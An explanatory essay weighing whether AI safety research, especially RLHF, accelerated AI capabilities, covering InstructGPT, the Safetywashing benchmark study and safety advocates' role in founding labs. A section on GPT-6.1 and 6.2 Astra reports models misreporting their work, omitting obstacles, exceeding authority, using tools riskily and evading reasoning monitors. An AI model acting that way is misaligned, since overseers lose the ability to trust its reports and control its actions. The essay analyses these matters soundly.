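In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Most researchers he had talked to thought training AI on human judgements, which are expensive to collect, was impractical. He wanted to show that it would work so that researchers could move on to the harder problem of supervising systems whose actions people can't easily evaluate.

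OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next word on web pages and often ignored what users asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the result, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
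2. The model produced several answers to each request, and the contractors ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
3. The first model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and further training pushed the first model towards answers with higher scores.

The third step can go wrong because a high score from the reward model isn't quite the same as a good answer. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

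Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Its extra training used less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than building a larger model.

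For customers, the safety method improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. It also made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but much more toxic text when they asked for it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within two months. How much of ChatGPT's commercial value came from RLHF depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Raters preferred the full method to the first step alone 73 percent of the time, and preferred it to plain GPT-3 by a larger margin. Suppose a chatbot is worth $100 million a month to its users with the full method, $85 million with only the first step, and $20 million with neither. If OpenAI would otherwise have stopped at the first step, RLHF adds $15 million a month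 rather than $80 million.

### Whether RLHF helped on balance

Christiano gives several reasons for thinking the early work was valuable. Researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same components. The work also gave safety researchers practice in implementing ideas.

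His critics think the harm outweighed these benefits, because RLHF made AI more profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and that RLHF was responsible for most of its success. Christiano thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also thought training on good sample conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

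Soon afterwards, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney seemed to offer a test. Habryka thought Microsoft had probably trained it without RLHF, and he called it "economically unviable" because it behaved so badly. Christiano suspected that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since Sydney kept repeating itself and earlier models without RLHF hadn't. Another commenter guessed that RLHF helps a model only modestly to give good answers but helps it more to avoid bad ones. If so, RLHF could still determine whether a company is willing to release a product.

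Habryka and Christiano disagreed less when they discussed the effect in weeks. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the $10 billion went more directly towards general AI, and partly because ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI, including early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

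A few weeks matter less than the argument might imply. If each year of delay reduces the good future's value by 1 percent, bringing that future forward by 12 weeks adds about 0.2 units in the running example. A fall of about 0.2 percentage points in the chance of success would cancel that gain. Barnett, who wants AI sooner, would count the 12 weeks as a benefit of RLHF.

Christiano also argues that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their business. If so, its early developers are less responsible for speeding up AI, but they also deserve less credit for making products better behaved. They can still claim credit for a head start on the next problems. Christiano concedes that much of this head start was wasted, because most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller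 than it needed. He thinks the most compelling argument against the work's impact is that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

Critics also worry that RLHF hides problems, since it trains models to avoid behaviour that *looks* bad. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. He thinks nobody should assume that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and that research on it needs a specific argument that it addresses an important failure.

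### Comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes judging research by its results instead of its motives. Suppose a researcher wants to improve on model A. Model B is safer than A but no more capable, while model C is both safer and more capable. The extra capability in model C is a *capability spillover*, meaning capability progress that results from safety work. A more capable model may avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage, so only model B is clearly an improvement.

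They recommend that researchers measure both how much a method improves a particular kind of safety and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy at classifying images. One of their examples is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image models tend to be better at this even without any safety work, but some methods improve anomaly detection without improving accuracy much.

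One objection is that researchers need more capable systems to study some long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that there are plenty of other safety problems to work on, and that the rest of the field will improve capability anyway.

They also speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but an actual ratio could be misleading. A method that made a model 20 percent safer and 10 percent more capable would raise the ratio, even if the new capability created more danger than the safety gain removed. Making a model worse at everything except safety would also raise it. Reporting the two measurements separately avoids both problems.

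Choosing what to measure is a harder problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite RLHF as work with predictable spillovers into capabilities, because people prefer answers from smarter models. Yet many standard tests would have shown no such spillover from InstructGPT's RLHF training, which made it worse than GPT-3 at some reading and translation tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and largely removed it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

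Safety work spilled over into capability mainly by letting people get more useful work out of the same model. "Capability" can mean what a system is able to do or what people can get it to do. Work that makes AI follow instructions almost by definition improves what people can get it to do, so a fair test has to include how useful the system becomes and how much more people use it.

### What safety benchmarks measure

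Companies often support claims about safety with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether these scores measure anything separate from capability. Their title refers to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika are among the authors, and the method has four steps:

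1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Combine each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models (the first principal component). This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.
3. Score the same models on safety benchmarks, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.
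4. Compare the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means that they are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −100 percent means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8 percent |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2 percent |
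| ANLI | Resisting trick questions written to fool older models | 81.5 percent |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 percent |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7 percent |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1 percent |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2 percent |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 percent |
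| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4 percent |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9 percent |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 percent |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 percent |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, they cite an 81.5 percent correlation between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams. The capability tests in their study had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so several of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test would. They conclude that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem.

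Small details can decide whether a benchmark's scores rise with capability. The BBQ benchmark has ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and clear ones, included for comparison. Capability had a correlation of −37.3 percent with scores on the ambiguous questions and 76.8 percent with scores on the clear ones. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the clear questions as a measure of safety.

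Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is another example. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence, while another is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, and root mean squared calibration error gives both a perfect score of 0. Another common measure, the Brier score, adds a term equal to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right. It gives the first model 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better, so the second seems better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent for performance on the Brier score and 20.1 percent for performance on root mean squared calibration error.

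To measure what safety work contributed, an analyst has to subtract the change that greater capability would have caused anyway. If a company's TruthfulQA score rises from 50 to 62, but the new model's greater capability would have raised it to 60, safety work added 2 points, not 12. Greater capability can also lower a score. If it would have lowered a score for avoiding sycophancy from 60 to 50, and safety work kept the score at 58, the company reports a loss of 2 points although its safety work added 8.

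Ren and colleagues similarly conclude that safety researchers should give less attention to problems that larger models will solve and more to those that will persist or grow. But a low correlation with capability doesn't mean that a problem is neglected. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent jailbreaks, for example, even though greater capability doesn't prevent them.

A strong correlation across models also doesn't prove that a particular technique is capability work. The companies with the most capable models might do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7 percent with capability among base models, which hadn't yet been trained as chatbots. Researchers can also largely remove the influence of model size by comparing one model's scores before and after applying a technique. Ren and colleagues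 accept that this works in principle, but warn that people tend to stop doing it once a benchmark becomes popular.

Researchers, like companies, may be tempted to describe capability work as safety work. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers may do so to win grants, and that people often assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. A funder who counts papers or benchmark gains could therefore pay for capability work by mistake.

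### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its safety hadn't kept up with its other improvements. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. But in tests it sometimes misreported what it had done and tried to use outside tools when this was risky. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also exceeded its authority without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

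Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between persistence and the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A persistent model looks for ways around obstacles, which is useful when a file is missing but dangerous when the model lacks permission. Training the model to tell these cases apart would pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test if it made unauthorised actions rarer without increasing the number of tasks the model completed. Even then, the training could make OpenAI willing to sell a model it would otherwise have withheld.

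To compare the four views, suppose such a model would give users $1 billion a month in benefits beyond those of existing models, until a better one replaces it after a year. Alignment work makes it fit for release after two months, so users get ten months of benefits. Without that work, OpenAI would have taken five months to find a cruder solution, such as restricting the model's access to tools, and users would have had the same monthly benefits for only seven months.

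| View | Credit for the alignment work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claims the whole value | $10 billion | The model was unusable without a solution |
| Safety claims only the change | $3 billion | Users would have had $7 billion of benefits anyway |
| Development and safety share credit | $1.5 billion | Development keeps $7 billion and they split the other $3 billion |
| Benefits belong to development | −$2 billion | Users waited two months |

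These figures depend on what OpenAI would otherwise have done. If it would have shelved the model for good, the second view would also give $10 billion, and the third would give $5 billion. The fourth view compares the outcome with an immediate release, so it has to include any harm from releasing too early. If that harm came to $4 billion, an immediate release would be worth $8 billion, and waiting for the alignment work would be worth $2 billion more.

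OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company claims that the model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. But passages from OpenAI's own safety report, quoted by the blog thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, show that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around the model, so the release alone doesn't show how much alignment improvements contributed to it.

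Making a model fit for release can increase the total risk. Suppose a company releases any model that it thinks has no more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. It withholds a model with a 5 percent chance, so that model poses no risk, ignoring the dangers of internal use. Alignment work then cuts the chance to 1 percent, and the company releases the model. The model is safer, but the world now faces a 1 percent risk that it would otherwise have avoided. Anyone who credits the alignment work with the benefits of the release also has to count that risk against it.

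### Safety advocates and the founding of AI companies

An older charge against the safety movement is that its early advocates sped up the race they feared. By warning that AI could become enormously powerful, they may have convinced ambitious people and their funders that it was worth building. Critics say advocates inspired some future leaders of AI companies, made introductions for DeepMind's cofounders and helped OpenAI get started.

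Christiano takes part of this charge seriously. He thinks the strongest case for harm concerns the role of safety-minded people in training language models, not RLHF. But he points out that ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that Alec Radford's work on training transformers to predict text had no connection with alignment. The second example is weaker because Radford did this work at OpenAI. If safety advocates were essential to founding the company, they may share some responsibility even for its research unrelated to safety.

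Suppose a group's influence brought advanced AI forward by five years, and the chance of a good future is now 85 percent. If each year of delay loses 1 percent of that future's value, a good future worth 100 units now would have been worth 95 without the group. The group could then claim a benefit of 0.85 × 5, or 4.25 units. But those five years would also have given safety researchers more time. If that had raised the chance of success to 88 percent, the expected value without the group would have been 0.88 × 95, or 83.6 units. The expected value with the group is 0.85 × 100, or 85 units, so its net contribution is only 1.4 units. If the extra time would have raised the chance of success above about 89.5 percent, the group did more harm than good.

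Advocates could reply that others would soon have founded similar companies. That reduces both their responsibility for the risk and their claim to the benefits. If others would have brought AI forward by four of the five years, the advocates can claim only one year of earlier benefits and are responsible for the risk added by losing one year of preparation.

A bolder claim is that advanced AI wouldn't exist without the safety movement. In the running example, the movement could then take credit for AI's net value of 75 units, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, but not for the full upside of 90. For a pessimist who thinks AI has only a 5 percent chance of going well even with safety work, the net value is 5 − 10, or −5 units. The pessimist would have to conclude that the movement had made the world worse by inspiring these companies, however valuable its later safety research was.

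None of this lowers the value of a grant for safety research today, since the companies already exist. But a donor considering funding a new AI company because its founders care about safety should count the risk it would add as well as the benefits.
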